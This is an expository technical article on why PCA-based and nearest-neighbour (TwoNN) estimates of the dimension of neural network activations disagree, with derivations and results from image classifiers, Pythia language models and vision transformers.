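# Why linear and nearest-neighbour estimates of the dimension of neural network activations disagree

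## Two ways to count the dimensions of a set of activations

A layer of a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called activations, with one number for each unit in the layer. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 axes, so a few thousand inputs give a few thousand points, which together form a shape. A wire has one dimension, a sheet has two, and a solid block has three. Researchers measure the dimension of activations to learn how many independent ways a network's internal description of its inputs can vary, and how that number changes from layer to layer.

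Two standard ways of measuring the dimension of a set of activations disagree widely. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) compared the two on the last hidden layer of VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the straight directions along which the points vary most, needed about 200 directions to account for 90% of the variance. TwoNN, which uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, gave a dimension of about 18. Ansuini and colleagues took the mismatch as a sign that the points lie on a curved surface. The two numbers measure quite different things, so judging that interpretation requires knowing what each one measures.

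### From a layer to a cloud of points

A layer of a trained network produces one vector of activations for each input. The vectors for a sample of N inputs, seen as points in space, form the layer's *activation cloud*. The *ambient dimension* is the number of coordinates in each vector, which is the width of the layer. In one experiment, Ansuini and colleagues ran 1,440 computer-rendered images of 40 objects through a version of VGG-16. Its fourth pooling layer has 100,352 units, so the cloud there has 1,440 points in 100,352 dimensions.

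With language models, researchers must also choose which vectors to use, because the model produces one for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the input. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) used only the vector of the last token of each sentence. It had 483 sentences per language and a Llama 3 model whose layers are 4,096 units wide, so each set of activations contained 483 points in 4,096 dimensions.

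A cloud therefore depends on both the layer and the set of inputs. Photographs of a single kind of object and photographs drawn from a thousand categories give different clouds in the same layer, and these clouds can differ in dimension. The clouds are also very sparse. Two points always lie on a line and three on a plane, and *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) notes that, in general, N points lie in a flat space of N − 1 dimensions. PCA on 483 sentences therefore cannot find more than 482 directions, even if the layer's activations would span more directions with more text.

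### Counting with variance

PCA starts from the covariance matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the average, over all inputs, of the product of coordinates i and j, each measured from its mean over the cloud. The diagonal entries are the variances of the units, and the other entries show which units rise and fall together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions in activation space, called the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the cloud along its eigenvector. The eigenvalues in decreasing order make up the *variance spectrum*, and their sum is the total variance.

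The *PC count* is the number of principal components needed to reach a stated share of the variance. Suppose the spectrum is 8, 1, 1, followed by zeros. The first component carries 80% of the variance and the first two carry 90%, so the PC count is 1 at 80%, 2 at 90% and 3 at 99%. The share is a convention. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, give 80% as a common choice in neuroscience. Ansuini and colleagues used 90% and called the resulting number ad hoc, since they found no clear gap in the spectrum to mark a natural cutoff.

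The *participation ratio* does away with the threshold, which is why *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) adopts it. It is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For the spectrum 8, 1, 1 this gives 10² / (64 + 1 + 1) = 100/66, or about 1.5. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly D. It is lower when the eigenvalues are unequal, and approaches 1 when a single direction carries nearly all the variance. Chun and colleagues describe it as a soft count of the non-zero eigenvalues, because adding a tiny eigenvalue raises the matrix's rank by one but barely changes the participation ratio. They also cite earlier work in which the leading components, taken up to the participation ratio, typically explained 70–80% of the variance. The participation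 ratio therefore tends to be below the PC count at 90%, and is often far below the count at 99%. Below, a *linear dimension* is any dimension computed from the variance spectrum.

Linear estimates of dimension also depend on sample size. Chun and colleagues show that the usual calculation of the participation ratio gives too low a value when there are few inputs. For vectors of similar length, in a layer where every unit is available, their approximation implies that one over the measured value is about one over the true value plus one over the number of inputs. As a rough illustration, a true participation ratio of 200 would be measured as about 141 in a sample of 483 inputs.

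When the n-th eigenvalue of the covariance matrix falls roughly as n to the power −α, α is called the *power-law exponent*. If α is small, the many weak directions in the tail together still hold a good deal of variance. An *outlier dimension* is a single coordinate whose variance or mean is far larger than that of the others. One with a large variance can dominate the covariance matrix, so it matters whether one first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Ansuini and colleagues did this, and so worked with correlations, though they report that the raw covariances gave qualitatively similar results.

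The last term is the *Gaussian surrogate*, which is artificial Gaussian data with the same covariance matrix as the activation cloud. A covariance matrix fixes only the variances and pairwise correlations, so clouds of very different shapes can share one, and the surrogate is the simplest of these. It has the same linear dimension as the original, apart from sampling error, so it is a useful control. If neighbours are spaced differently in the two clouds, the cause must be some structure that the covariance matrix leaves out.

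### Counting with neighbours

The *intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally, in the limit of small neighbourhoods. One way to estimate it is to count the points inside a ball centred on one of them and measure how the count grows with the ball's radius r. If the points fill d dimensions evenly around the centre, the count grows as rᵈ. Doubling the radius therefore doubles the count on a wire, quadruples it on a sheet and multiplies it by eight in a solid block.

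Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, formalise this as the pointwise dimension. Let m(r) be the share of the whole distribution that lies within distance r of a point. The pointwise dimension at that point is the limit of log m(r) / log r as r goes to zero. If m(r) = c·rᵈ for some constant c, then log m(r) = log c + d·log r. Dividing by log r gives d + log c / log r, and the second term goes to zero as r does, leaving d. Mathematicians have several other definitions, but Binnie and colleagues point out that the main ones agree for a manifold (a smooth surface of any dimension), provided the points are spread over it with an ordinary density.

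This limit cannot be taken in a finite sample, because a small enough ball contains only the point at its centre. One can also draw a single curve through every point of any dataset, which would make its dimension one. Binnie and colleagues conclude that only the distribution behind a finite dataset has an intrinsic dimension, and the dataset itself does not. An estimator has to infer that dimension at the distances available in the sample, and the estimate can change with the distance. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, put 50,000 points on a flat plane and added very slight noise in 20 directions. With around 1,000 of the points, TwoNN gave 2. With many more, the neighbours were close enough together for the noise to matter, and the estimate rose. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional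 Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, report a more extreme case, in which TwoNN returned 2.99 for 5,000 points on a noisy spiral in three-dimensional space, although the spiral has only one free parameter.

TwoNN is based on a short probability argument. The number of points in a ball depends on both d and the density of the points, which is unknown. Facco and colleagues found a quantity that depends on d but not on the density.

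Take one point and let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Assume that around this point, out as far as the second neighbour, the others are scattered at random with a constant density ρ in d dimensions. A ball of radius r has volume ω·rᵈ, where ω is a constant that depends only on d. Let v₁ be the volume of the ball that just reaches the first neighbour, and v₂ the volume of the shell between the first neighbour and the second:

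v₁ = ω·r₁ᵈ and v₂ = ω·(r₂ᵈ − r₁ᵈ)

If points are scattered at random, a region of volume v is empty with probability e^(−ρv). So v₁ and v₂ each exceed v with that probability, independently of each other, which means both follow an exponential distribution with rate ρ.

Now compare the two volumes. For a given v₁, the chance that v₂ is more than t times as large is e^(−ρ·t·v₁). Averaging over all the values that v₁ can take gives

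P(v₂/v₁ > t) = ∫ ρ·e^(−ρv)·e^(−ρtv) dv = 1/(1 + t)

and ρ has gone. (At t = 1 the answer is one half, as it should be, since neither volume is favoured.) Write μ for the ratio of distances r₂/r₁. From the formulas for the volumes, v₂/v₁ = μᵈ − 1. The event μ > x is therefore the same as the event v₂/v₁ > xᵈ − 1, and

P(μ > x) = 1/xᵈ, for x of 1 or more.

This is a Pareto law with exponent d. The dimension d is its only unknown, and each point in the cloud gives one observed value of μ.

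The rest is ordinary estimation. The probability density of μ is d·μ^(−d−1). If one treats the N ratios as independent, the likelihood of d is the product of N such terms, and its logarithm is

N·log d − (d + 1)·Σ log μᵢ

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives N/d = Σ log μᵢ, so the maximum sits at

d = N / Σ log μᵢ

which is one over the average logarithm of the distance ratio. Denti and colleagues use N − 1 in place of N, which removes a small bias. The ratios are not quite independent, since nearby points share neighbours, but Ansuini and colleagues report that restricting the product to non-overlapping triplets of points hardly changes the result. Facco and colleagues originally fitted a straight line instead: the Pareto law makes −log P(μ > x) proportional to log x, with slope d. They left out the 10% of points with the largest ratios, because a few stray points can tilt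 the line.

Under the Pareto law, half of all points should have a ratio below 2^(1/d). This median is about 1.41 for d = 2, 1.039 for d = 18 and 1.0035 for d = 200. TwoNN therefore distinguishes 18 dimensions from 200 by whether the second neighbour is typically about 4% farther away than the first or about 0.35% farther. The width of the layer does not appear in the formula, which uses only the distances between points. When Ansuini and colleagues placed artificial data of known dimension in a space of 100,000 dimensions, the estimates were not noticeably less accurate.

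Two estimators related to TwoNN use more distant neighbours. The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) of Levina and Bickel divides the distance to the k-th neighbour by the distance to each nearer one, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal of that average. For k = 2 it reduces to TwoNN. GRIDE, introduced by Denti and colleagues, uses the ratio of the distances to two higher-order neighbours, for example the 32nd and the 64th, so it estimates the dimension over larger distances and is less affected by noise. Schulte and Rügamer show that all three estimate the pointwise dimension. A *nearest-neighbour estimate* is an estimate of intrinsic dimension based on any of these distance ratios.

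### Ambient space, linear span and intrinsic dimension

Much confusion comes from conflating three notions of dimension. The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates, and it carries no information about the cloud. The linear span of a cloud is the smallest flat space that contains all of it, whether or not that space passes through the origin. Its dimension equals the number of non-zero eigenvalues in the variance spectrum. The intrinsic dimension is the local count from the algebra on the previous pages.

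A flat sheet in a layer of 4,096 units has ambient dimension 4,096. Its span is a plane, which has dimension 2. Its intrinsic dimension is also 2, because two coordinates are enough to describe it locally. A circle drawn on the sheet still spans the plane, since no line contains a circle, but its intrinsic dimension is 1, because a single angle fixes each point. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (Humphries, 2020) makes the same point with a saddle-shaped potato crisp, a two-dimensional surface that takes up three dimensions of space.

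The term "embedding dimension" has two meanings in these papers. Humphries, like Jazayeri and Ostojic, uses it for the linear notion, the number of straight directions that the cloud occupies. Jazayeri and Ostojic define it in practice as a count of principal components. Ansuini and colleagues use it for the ambient dimension, which is the number of units in the layer. A reader who moves between the neuroscience and machine-learning papers can easily confuse the two.

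One inequality holds exactly:

intrinsic dimension ≤ dimension of the linear span ≤ ambient dimension

If a smooth manifold lies entirely in a flat space of k dimensions, then every direction in which one can move along it also lies in that space, so at most k of those directions are independent. Humphries concludes from this that a linear method gives an upper limit on the intrinsic dimension.

That is right for the full span, but it fails for the linear dimensions that people actually report, because these leave directions out. For example, a Gaussian cloud with the earlier spectrum of 8, 1, 1 fills three dimensions even at small scales, so its span and its intrinsic dimension are both 3. Yet its PC count at 90% is 2 and its participation ratio is 1.5. The table compares this cloud with points spread evenly over a square sheet and around a circle. Its entries are simple calculations.

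| Cloud in a layer of 4,096 units | Linear span | Intrinsic dimension | PC count at 90% | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square flat sheet | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Circle | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gaussian with variances 8, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

Humphries seems to make this mistake. He discusses a recording of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, in which 128 linear components accounted for about 86% of the variance, and he treats 128 as an upper limit on the intrinsic dimension. But the remaining 14% could include many more directions, and an upper limit would have to count those too, unless there is an argument that they are noise.

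Nearest-neighbour estimates can also break the inequality by being too high. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) says that any sensible estimator should return at most m for a Gaussian cloud with only m non-zero variances. The TwoNN formula has no such ceiling. It inverts an average of logarithms and can return any positive number. Facco and colleagues tried it on a heavy-tailed cloud in 20 dimensions and got 22.16 after discarding the most extreme ratios, but 6.05 with all the points kept in. Underestimates are also common, because with a limited number of points the method tends to return too low a value once the true dimension passes about 20.

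The *dimension gap* is the linear dimension divided by the nearest-neighbour estimate for the same activation cloud. For the last hidden layer of VGG-16 it is 200/18, or about 11. A gap means little unless one also states which measure of linear dimension was used. The circle has a gap of 2, while the Gaussian cloud in the table, given a perfect estimate of its intrinsic dimension, would have a gap of 0.67 using its PC count at 90% and 0.5 using its participation ratio. From the exact inequality, we would expect a curved cloud to have a gap above 1, so it is unsurprising that VGG-16 has one, but the size of its gap is harder to explain.

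## How large the gap is in trained networks

The gap of about 11 in VGG-16 comes from a single layer of one network. Comparing it with other gaps requires a linear dimension and a nearest-neighbour estimate for the same activation cloud, and few papers give both. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) reports both for language models. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) reports both for vision transformers, which process images with the kind of architecture most language models use. The table compares some of their results with the VGG-16 result.

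| Study | Activation cloud | Inputs | Linear criterion | Linear dimension | TwoNN | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues | VGG-16, last hidden layer | Photographs, apparently 500 per category | PC count at 90% | about 200 | about 18 | about 11 |
| Lee and colleagues | Pythia language models, average over layers | 10,000 word sequences | PC count at 99% | order of 1,000 | order of 10 | order of 100 |
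| Lee and colleagues | Same models | 10,000 intact sentences | Participation ratio | below TwoNN | order of 10 | below 1 |
| Basile and colleagues | CLIP, first MLP block | 80,000 photographs | PC count at 99% | 8 | 12.6 | 0.64 |
| Basile and colleagues | DINOv2, last MLP block | 80,000 photographs | PC count at 99% | 917 | 15.4 | 60 |

The gaps range from below 1 to around 100. Some of this variation reflects real differences between layers and networks, but much of it comes from the choice of linear criterion, and some from the number of inputs.

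### Image classifiers

Ansuini and colleagues report that the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance is one or two orders of magnitude higher than the TwoNN estimate. They give both figures only for VGG-16, where the gap is at the low end of that range. Their TwoNN results are more detailed. They took the seven largest categories of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, ran 500 pictures from each through 14 trained networks, and estimated the dimension of each category separately. In the VGG and ResNet families, the average estimate peaked at 100 to 120 between a fifth and two-fifths of the way through the network, then fell steadily to a low value in the last hidden layer.

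They suspect that the early rise happens because raw images vary most in ways that are useless for recognising objects, such as overall brightness, and the first layers remove this variation. To test this, they took images of handwritten digits, on which a small network had shown no early rise, and brightened each image uniformly by a random amount. The TwoNN estimate for the inputs fell from about 13 to about 3, and the estimate now rose in the early layers. So a low estimate near the input may only mean that the data vary very strongly along one direction.

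The PC count and the TwoNN estimate varied differently across layers. In VGG-16, the PC count's profile had much the same shape before and after training, whereas the TwoNN profile was nearly flat before training.

The number of images also limits how large the gap can be. The layer-by-layer comparison with PCA seems to use the same single-category samples, and 500 images span at most 499 directions. If TwoNN gives 100 on such a sample, the PCA estimate can be at most 5 times as large. A tenfold gap requires a TwoNN estimate below 50, and a hundredfold gap requires one below 5. On samples this small, the gap therefore cannot be "one or two orders of magnitude" throughout the network, and the two estimates must be fairly close in the middle layers.

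Ansuini and colleagues also ran TwoNN on the last hidden layer of each network, using about 2,000 training images from all ImageNet categories. The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet, and networks with lower estimates made fewer errors on new images (the correlation with the error rate was 0.94). Here they compared the estimates with the layer widths, which ranged from 512 to 4,096 units.

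Comparing the TwoNN estimate with a layer's width is easy to mistake for comparing it with the PCA estimate, since TwoNN gives the much smaller number in both cases. For the last hidden layer of VGG-16, the width divided by the TwoNN estimate is about 228, while the dimension gap is 11. The difference is far greater in the fourth pooling layer of a version of VGG-16 adapted to 1,440 rendered images. TwoNN gave about 19 there against a width of 100,352, a ratio of about 5,300, but with only 1,440 images the gap can be at most 76.

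In language models, measuring the gap also requires running PCA as well as TwoNN. Suppose TwoNN gives 20 in a layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, which is 768 units wide. The cloud then has far fewer local dimensions than the layer has units, but that could be true of a flat cloud too. If 40 principal components held 90% of the variance, the gap would be a factor of 2, and if it took 600, the gap would be a factor of 30.

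In *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues (2019) found a similar rise and fall in nearest-neighbour estimates. They trained one network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They kept the layer widths as constant as they could, so that changes in dimension would not simply follow changes in width. They estimated the dimension of each class with the method of Facco and colleagues and with a second method that covers longer distances. The second method links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, measures distances along the links, and finds the hypersphere whose distances match best.

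Both estimates rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. They were nearly equal in the trained ResNet, which is some evidence that the low values do not depend only on the very closest pairs of points. Recanatesi and colleagues also remark that PCA and related methods largely overestimate the dimension, but they do not show the data, and the remark concerns the input images rather than the layers. Their results support the rise and fall of nearest-neighbour estimates across layers, but do not give the size of the gap between those estimates and linear ones.

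### Language models

The largest gaps come from language models. Most of Lee and colleagues' results are for Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They generated 17-word sentences from an artificial grammar with 12 variable slots and 50 possible words for each slot, and took the last token's vector in each layer. Each cloud had 10,000 points, more than the number of units in any layer, so the sample size did not limit the PC count. The PC count at 99% of the variance was on the order of 1,000, while TwoNN gave values on the order of 10. The MLE gave nearly the same results as TwoNN. The orders of magnitude were the same for 17-word sequences from the Pile, the collection of books, web text and code used to train Pythia.

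The two numbers respond very differently to the width of the layer. Lee and colleagues averaged each dimension over the layers of a model and fitted a straight line through seven Pythia sizes:

| Text | Extra principal components (99%) per 1,000 units of width | Extra TwoNN dimensions per 1,000 units of width |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 812 | 1.7 |
| Grammar, all 12 slots independent | 460 | 2.3 |
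| Grammar, words tied in blocks of four | 357 | −0.3 |
| Grammar, 12 slots independent, words shuffled | 624 | 1.1 |

A wider model in this family therefore has a larger gap almost automatically, because its activations spread over more linear directions while the nearest-neighbour estimate barely changes. A larger gap alone does not show that a larger model's activations have a more complicated shape than a smaller model's.

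Lee and colleagues conclude that the TwoNN estimate is robust to width. This is fair if its growth is compared with that of the PC count, but less so if it is compared with the size of the estimate itself. At the rate for the Pile, 4,000 extra units would add about 7 dimensions to an estimate of the order of 10, and the trend is statistically significant (p < 0.001). The fitted slope is steeper for the grammar with 12 independent slots, but with only seven models it is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

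To find out what each estimate depends on, they varied the grammar from a version in which all 12 slots vary independently to one in which neighbouring words are tied together in blocks of four, leaving only three independent choices per sentence. Both estimates fell as the grammar became more restricted. Shuffling the words of each sentence, however, lowered the TwoNN estimate and raised the PC count, which widened the gap. Because the two moved in opposite directions, TwoNN cannot simply be returning a fixed fraction of the linear dimension.

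They interpret the PC count as reflecting the surface variety of the text and the TwoNN estimate as reflecting its meaning. They measured surface variety by compressing each dataset with gzip, a file-compression program, reasoning that more varied text compresses less. In seven of the nine models they tested, which included Llama 3 and Mistral, the rank correlation between compressed size and the average PC count was 0.86 or more. None of the nine correlations with the TwoNN estimate was statistically significant.

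The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is missing only when intact and shuffled sentences are pooled. Within each group, the freer grammars compress less and have higher TwoNN estimates. Pooling hides this because shuffled text compresses badly but has low TwoNN estimates. When Lee and colleagues combined grammars of several sentence lengths, the correlation with the TwoNN estimate was between 0.5 and 0.6 in the three Pythia models they plotted. So the nearest-neighbour estimate does track surface variety, though less closely than the PC count does. The effect of shuffling supports their interpretation better.

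The TwoNN value is also not a count of the independent choices in the grammar. Going from three choices to twelve raised the estimate by around 25 in the trained models, rather than nine. Besides, a choice among 50 words is not a continuous coordinate.

Training changes both estimates. In the three Pythia models that Lee and colleagues followed from the start of training, the TwoNN estimate fell sharply shortly before step 1,000 and then spread out across the layers. Scores on language tasks began to rise at about the same time. The PC count also shifted around then, but only the TwoNN estimate developed a response to shuffling. Early in training, the TwoNN estimate differed between the free and restricted grammars even when the words were shuffled. After about step 1,000, this difference mostly disappeared for shuffled text but remained for intact sentences.

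### Vision transformers

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which gather information from different parts of the input, and an MLP block, which transforms the result. Each head and block adds its output to a running total, so one can collect a separate activation cloud for each. Basile and colleagues did this with 80,000 ImageNet photographs and five networks of the same size, ViT-Large, that were trained in different ways. The study later became a chapter of Maiorca's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026).

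In the attention heads of the first layers, the PC count at 99% and the TwoNN estimate were nearly equal. In deeper layers, the TwoNN estimate rose until about the middle of the network and then fell, much as in the older image classifiers, while the PC count kept rising to the end. Basile and colleagues infer that the early heads are close to linear and the later ones lie on more curved manifolds. The variance also spread over more directions with depth, with the first principal component holding around half of a head's variance in the early layers and around a tenth in the late ones.

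The width of a single attention head limits the gap between its linear and nearest-neighbour estimates. A ViT-Large layer is 1,024 units wide and has 16 heads, so each head computes only 64 numbers, which a linear map then places in the wider space. A linear map cannot add dimensions, so a head's cloud spans at most about 64 directions. If TwoNN gives 15 for a head, the linear estimate can be at most about four times the TwoNN estimate, whatever the shape of the cloud.

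MLP blocks do not have this bottleneck, and their gaps are much larger. Basile and colleagues give the PC count at 99% and the TwoNN estimate for all 24 blocks of each network. The table shows three of these blocks, with the two values in that order and the gap in brackets.

| Network | First block | Thirteenth block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 6 / 9.0 (0.66) | 445 / 27.3 (16) | 474 / 17.6 (27) |
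| CLIP | 8 / 12.6 (0.64) | 492 / 33.5 (15) | 533 / 19.5 (27) |
| DINOv2 | 12 / 10.3 (1.2) | 113 / 22.5 (5.0) | 917 / 15.4 (60) |
| ViT | 31 / 13.0 (2.4) | 866 / 37.3 (23) | 922 / 19.1 (48) |
| BLIP | 27 / 15.4 (1.8) | 159 / 24.2 (6.6) | 184 / 16.0 (12) |

All five networks use the same architecture and were given the same photographs, yet the gap in the last block varies by a factor of five. The TwoNN estimates there range only from 15.4 to 19.5. Nearly all of the variation comes from the PC count, which is 184 in BLIP and 922 in ViT.

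The gap can also widen for different reasons. In DINOv2 it grows twelvefold between the thirteenth block and the last, mainly because the variance spreads over many more directions, making the PC count eight times as large. In ViT the PC count is almost the same in the fifteenth block (925) as in the last (922), but the TwoNN estimate, which is based on distances between neighbours, falls from 45 to 19, so the gap rises from 20 to 48. Treating the ratio as a measure of curvature would mean explaining both increases in the same way.

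The gap does not grow with depth in every network either. In BLIP, it reaches about 7 in the middle of the network, falls to 2.2 in the twentieth block, and is 12 in the last. A single principal component accounts for 80% of the variance in the twentieth block.

### Small and reversed gaps

Five of the 120 MLP blocks have a gap below 1, which means that the number of principal components needed to reach 99% of the variance is smaller than the TwoNN estimate of the dimension. These are the first blocks of CLIP and OpenCLIP and three blocks of DINOv2. In each, the first principal component accounts for at least 76% of the variance.

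A dominant first component makes the 99% criterion easier to meet. In the eighth block of DINOv2, the first component holds 84% of the variance, so the others need to supply only 15 of the remaining 16 percentage points, or about 94% of what is left. PCA reaches 99% with 15 components, while TwoNN gives 17.6. The directions beyond the fifteenth carry little variance, but they can still change which points are nearest neighbours and so affect the TwoNN estimate. A dominant component does not always make the TwoNN estimate the larger one. In the third block of OpenCLIP, the first component holds 85% of the variance and the gap is still 2.

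Fewer than 50 principal components explained 99% of the variance in the middle layers of Pythia-160m, one of the smaller language models, on shuffled text. Lee and colleagues attribute this to outlier dimensions.

The gap reversed when they replaced the PC count with the participation ratio, which came out below the TwoNN estimate for intact sentences. (The plot captions give the opposite direction, but the text states this one twice and the argument depends on it.) They argued that the intrinsic dimension cannot exceed the linear dimension, so they called the result nonsensical and did not interpret it. But that limit applies only to the dimension of the full linear span, and in these clouds the leading components, taken up to the participation ratio, held just 60–80% of the variance. For the same models and sentences, the gap is therefore on the order of 100 when measured with the PC count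 and below 1 when measured with the participation ratio.

A rough example shows how large the effect of the criterion can be. Suppose a cloud has 1,000 directions whose variances fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and TwoNN gives a dimension of 18.

| Linear criterion | Linear dimension | Gap if TwoNN gives 18 |
|---|---|---|
| PC count at 99% | 928 | 52 |
| PC count at 90% | 473 | 26 |
| Participation ratio | 34 | 1.9 |

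With this spectrum, raising the criterion from 90% to 99% doubles the gap. The VGG-16 figure uses 90%, while the Pythia and vision transformer figures use 99%, so the larger numbers for the newer networks do not by themselves show that the two kinds of dimension disagree more in transformers than in older image classifiers. Testing that would require using the same criterion for every network, with enough inputs that the sample size does not limit the PC count.

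## Curved manifolds that fill many linear directions

A circle has a gap of only 2. If curvature explains the gap in VGG-16, as Ansuini and colleagues proposed, or the much larger gap in Pythia, the cloud of activations must bend far more than a circle does.

### A closed curve with many frequencies

Take an angle θ and turn it into 2m coordinates:

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos mθ, sin mθ)

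As θ runs from 0 to 2π, the point traces a closed curve. θ alone determines its position, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. If the values of θ are evenly spread, every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1/2, and no two coordinates are correlated. The covariance matrix therefore has 2m equal eigenvalues, so the participation ratio is exactly 2m.

For m = 50 the participation ratio is 100, the PC count at 90% is 90, and the PC count at 99% is 99, although the curve is one-dimensional. A round Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions has the same covariance matrix, apart from scale, so PCA gives the same dimension for the curve as for the cloud. The curve is very tangled. It lies on a sphere of radius 7 and is about 1,300 units long, enough to go around that sphere 29 times.

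TwoNN finds the single dimension only if the points are close enough together. The squared distance between the points at θ and θ + δ is

2(1 − cos δ) + 2(1 − cos 2δ) + … + 2(1 − cos mδ)

When δ is much smaller than 1/m, each term is close to k²δ², where k is its frequency, so the distance grows in proportion to δ, as it would along a straight line. Once δ passes about π/m, which is 0.06 for m = 50, the cosines largely cancel and the distance levels off near √(2m), or 10, however far apart the two points are along the curve.

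Neighbours must therefore be closer together than the finest wiggle of the curve. With 1,000 random points, the nearest neighbour is on average 0.003 radians away, and TwoNN returns about 1. With a handful of points, nearly all are about 10 apart, so the distance ratios are close to 1 and the estimate is much too high. A thousand points are plenty for one curve, but many more are needed when there are several variables.

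### Units tuned to one variable

A very common kind of neural code produces a curve like this. Many neurons respond most strongly to a preferred value of some variable, such as the direction an animal's head points, and less strongly to values farther away. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, worked out how many principal components it takes to describe such a population's activity.

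Let the variable x run around a circle of length 1, and let unit n have the preferred value cₙ. With Gaussian tuning, its response is

yₙ = exp(−(x − cₙ)² / 2σ²)

where σ is the tuning width, as a fraction of the variable's whole range. Now multiply the responses of two units and average over x. The result depends only on the difference Δ between their preferred values, and is proportional to exp(−Δ²/4σ²). De and Chaudhuri call this function the correlation profile.

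If the preferred values are evenly spaced, each row of the covariance matrix is a copy of the row above, shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are sines and cosines, and its eigenvalues are the Fourier transform of the profile, meaning the strengths of the frequencies that make it up. The Fourier transform of a Gaussian is another Gaussian, so

λₚ is proportional to exp(−4π²σ²p²), for p = 0, ±1, ±2, …

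The values p and −p stand for the cosine and sine of the same frequency. Apart from a rotation, and a constant term for p = 0, the cloud is the multi-frequency curve again, except that the variance now falls as the frequency rises. (De and Chaudhuri do not subtract the mean before computing their eigenvalues. Subtracting it lowers the count by at most one.)

The PC count follows from the shape of this spectrum. Plotted against p, the eigenvalues form a bell curve with standard deviation 1/(2√2·πσ). About 95% of the area under a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, and the number of whole numbers in that interval is roughly its width:

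L₀.₉₅ = 1.96 / (√2·πσ)

For σ = 0.1 this gives 4.4. Adding up the eigenvalues directly, with the mean removed, shows that the four directions for frequencies 1 and 2 hold about 97% of the variance. Halving the tuning width σ doubles the count, so a count of 100 would need a σ of about 0.0044.

The inverse relation between width and count does not depend on the Gaussian shape, because a function confined to a small region always has a widely spread Fourier transform. De and Chaudhuri use one version of this principle to show that if each unit has non-zero correlations with only K of the N units, at least N/K of the eigenvalues are non-zero.

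The result also applies to networks whose individual units do not look tuned, because rotating the cloud of activations leaves its eigenvalues unchanged. It depends on two inputs producing similar activations only when their values of x are close.

### Several variables at once

The count grows much faster when each unit responds to a particular combination of D variables. The distance in the tuning formula is then measured in D dimensions, and p becomes a list of D whole numbers:

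λₚ is proportional to exp(−4π²σ²(p₁² + … + p_D²))

Each point of a D-dimensional lattice corresponds to one eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues shrink with distance from the origin. The number of principal components needed for 95% of the variance is the number of lattice points inside the ball that holds 95% of a D-dimensional Gaussian. The ball's radius grows with D, because most of a high-dimensional Gaussian lies in a shell at a distance proportional to √D/σ. The number of lattice points in the ball grows roughly as the radius to the power D. De and Chaudhuri conclude that the number of principal components needed rises exponentially with the number of variables.

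The table gives rough figures for σ = 0.1, based on De and Chaudhuri's formula. They use the volume of the ball to approximate the number of lattice points.

| Variables (D) | Radius of the 95% ball | Principal components for 95% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | about 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.8 | about 24 | 12 |
| 3 | 3.1 | about 130 | 43 |
| 4 | 3.5 | about 710 | 180 |

For eight variables, De and Chaudhuri give more than 600,000 components. No layer in the networks discussed so far is wide enough to hold such a code. Five variables would need about 3,900 components, nearly the maximum for a layer with 4,096 units. The count is also very sensitive to the tuning width σ. Doubling σ divides the count for D variables by about 2 to the power D, so four variables with σ = 0.2 need only about 44 components, 11 times the number of variables.

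The participation ratio can grow exponentially with the number of variables even when tuning is broad. De and Chaudhuri also consider units whose response is a product, with one factor for each variable. Each factor can be a broad S-shaped curve that rises across the variable's whole range. The eigenvalues of the full population are then all the products of one eigenvalue from each variable, so the participation ratio is the product of the separate participation ratios. If each variable alone had a participation ratio of 2, ten variables together would have a participation ratio of 1,024.

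De and Chaudhuri's calculations leave out noise, which would only raise the linear dimension. They also assume enough units to cover every combination of values, so a finite recording can show a much lower linear dimension. In a simulation described in *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025), the linear dimension kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, although a lower-dimensional system drove them. The paper notes that the rise could level off with more neurons. De and Chaudhuri expect exponential growth in linear dimension to break down only when tuning is so wide that every unit responds substantially to every value of the variable.

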